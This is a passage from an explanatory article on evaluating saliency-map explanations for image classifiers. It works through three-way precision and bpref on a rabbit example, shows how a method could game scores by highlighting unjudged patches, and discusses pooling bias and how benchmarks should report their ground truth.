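Ordinary precision counts the burrow as a mistake and gives 3/8, or 0.38. The three-way rule ignores it and gives 3/(3+1), or 0.75. The chance level also rises from 4/20 (0.20) to 4/9 (0.44), so part of the improvement comes from the rule itself. Without more tests, the true precision could be anywhere from 3/8, if none of the highlighted unjudged patches matter, to 7/8, if they all do.

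Bpref needs the order of the patches. Suppose the map ranks them rabbit, burrow, rabbit, burrow, strip, burrow, rabbit, burrow, strip, rabbit, with the rest below. The four rabbit patches have zero, zero, one and two strip patches above them, so

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5}{4} = 0.81.$$

The data strip's label comes from changing the network's input. A person's opinion wouldn't be a safe substitute, because a radiologist would label the "L" and "R" markers on an X-ray irrelevant, and a saliency map that faithfully showed a pneumonia network relying on them would again lose points.

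### Hiding in the unjudged area

A method can exploit the three-way rule by placing doubtful attribution on unjudged patches. A map that highlights the rabbit and all 11 unjudged patches has an ordinary precision of 0.27, but its three-way precision and recall are both 1.00. Its bpref can be 1.00 even if it ranks every patch of grass above the rabbit.

Limiting the number of highlighted patches doesn't solve this. With a limit of eight, a map could highlight the four rabbit patches and four patches of grass and still score 1.00, higher than the map that highlights the burrow. The evaluator has to test the unjudged patches that the maps highlight. If replacing the burrow lowers the network's score and replacing the grass doesn't, the map with the burrow rises to 7/8, or 0.88, and the map with the grass falls to 4/8, or 0.50.

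As in pooling, a benchmark maker could test only the patches that each method ranks highest, replacing them and labeling them by the effect on the model's output. Patches would have to be replaced in groups as well as one at a time, in case the evidence is redundant.

The approach would also share a weakness of pooling. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, describes pooling as inherently biased against systems that didn't contribute to the pool. A new saliency method might highlight patches that no earlier method had found, so the patches it ranks highest need testing too.

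Ignoring unjudged items doesn't remove this bias. Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random, and they note that bpref is valid if relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rank are equally likely to have been judged. In one collection, only 70 of the 124 sets of results had contributed to the pool, yet bpref still agreed closely with mean average precision. They took some reassurance from this but wanted more evidence before trusting bpref with very new kinds of system. Image annotators usually mark only the object, so the evidence they leave out isn't random, and a three-way score based on their marks shows little about whether a map handles context correctly.

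### What to report

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from human choices and that researchers should report those choices. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate. After the researchers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Neither set of labels is right in general, because someone planning a rover landing has to decide which distinctions matter. Högberg and colleagues call this *situated reliability*, meaning that results are reliable for a particular context.

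Some annotations are more suitable than others for testing explanations, and interventions can distinguish them by testing whether a network relies on the marked parts. A benchmark should therefore state whether its ground truth is what people marked, what generated the label, or what the model relies on.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for describing a new score. The form covers which property the score measures, what it assumes, how researchers validated it, how it could be gamed and when it is known to fail. In their completed example for the deletion test, they warn that a method could do well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. They call this a "high" score, although a low score is better in the usual version of the test, so a card should also state which direction is better.

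The form describes a score, and has no separate entry for who made the annotation or whether the model relies on it. A benchmark needs both. For the map that found the burrow, before anyone tested the unjudged patches, a short report could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Meaning of ground truth | What this network relies on |
| Source of the labels | A person outlined the animal and the data strip; replacement tests set their labels |
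| Evidence of reliance | Score for "rabbit" falls by 0.18 without the animal and by 0.02 without the strip |
| Unjudged | 11 of 20 patches, including 4 of the 8 highlighted |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.75 on judged patches; 0.38 to 0.88 depending on the rest |
| Random map | 0.44 on judged patches |
| Known failure | A map can highlight any unjudged patch without losing points |
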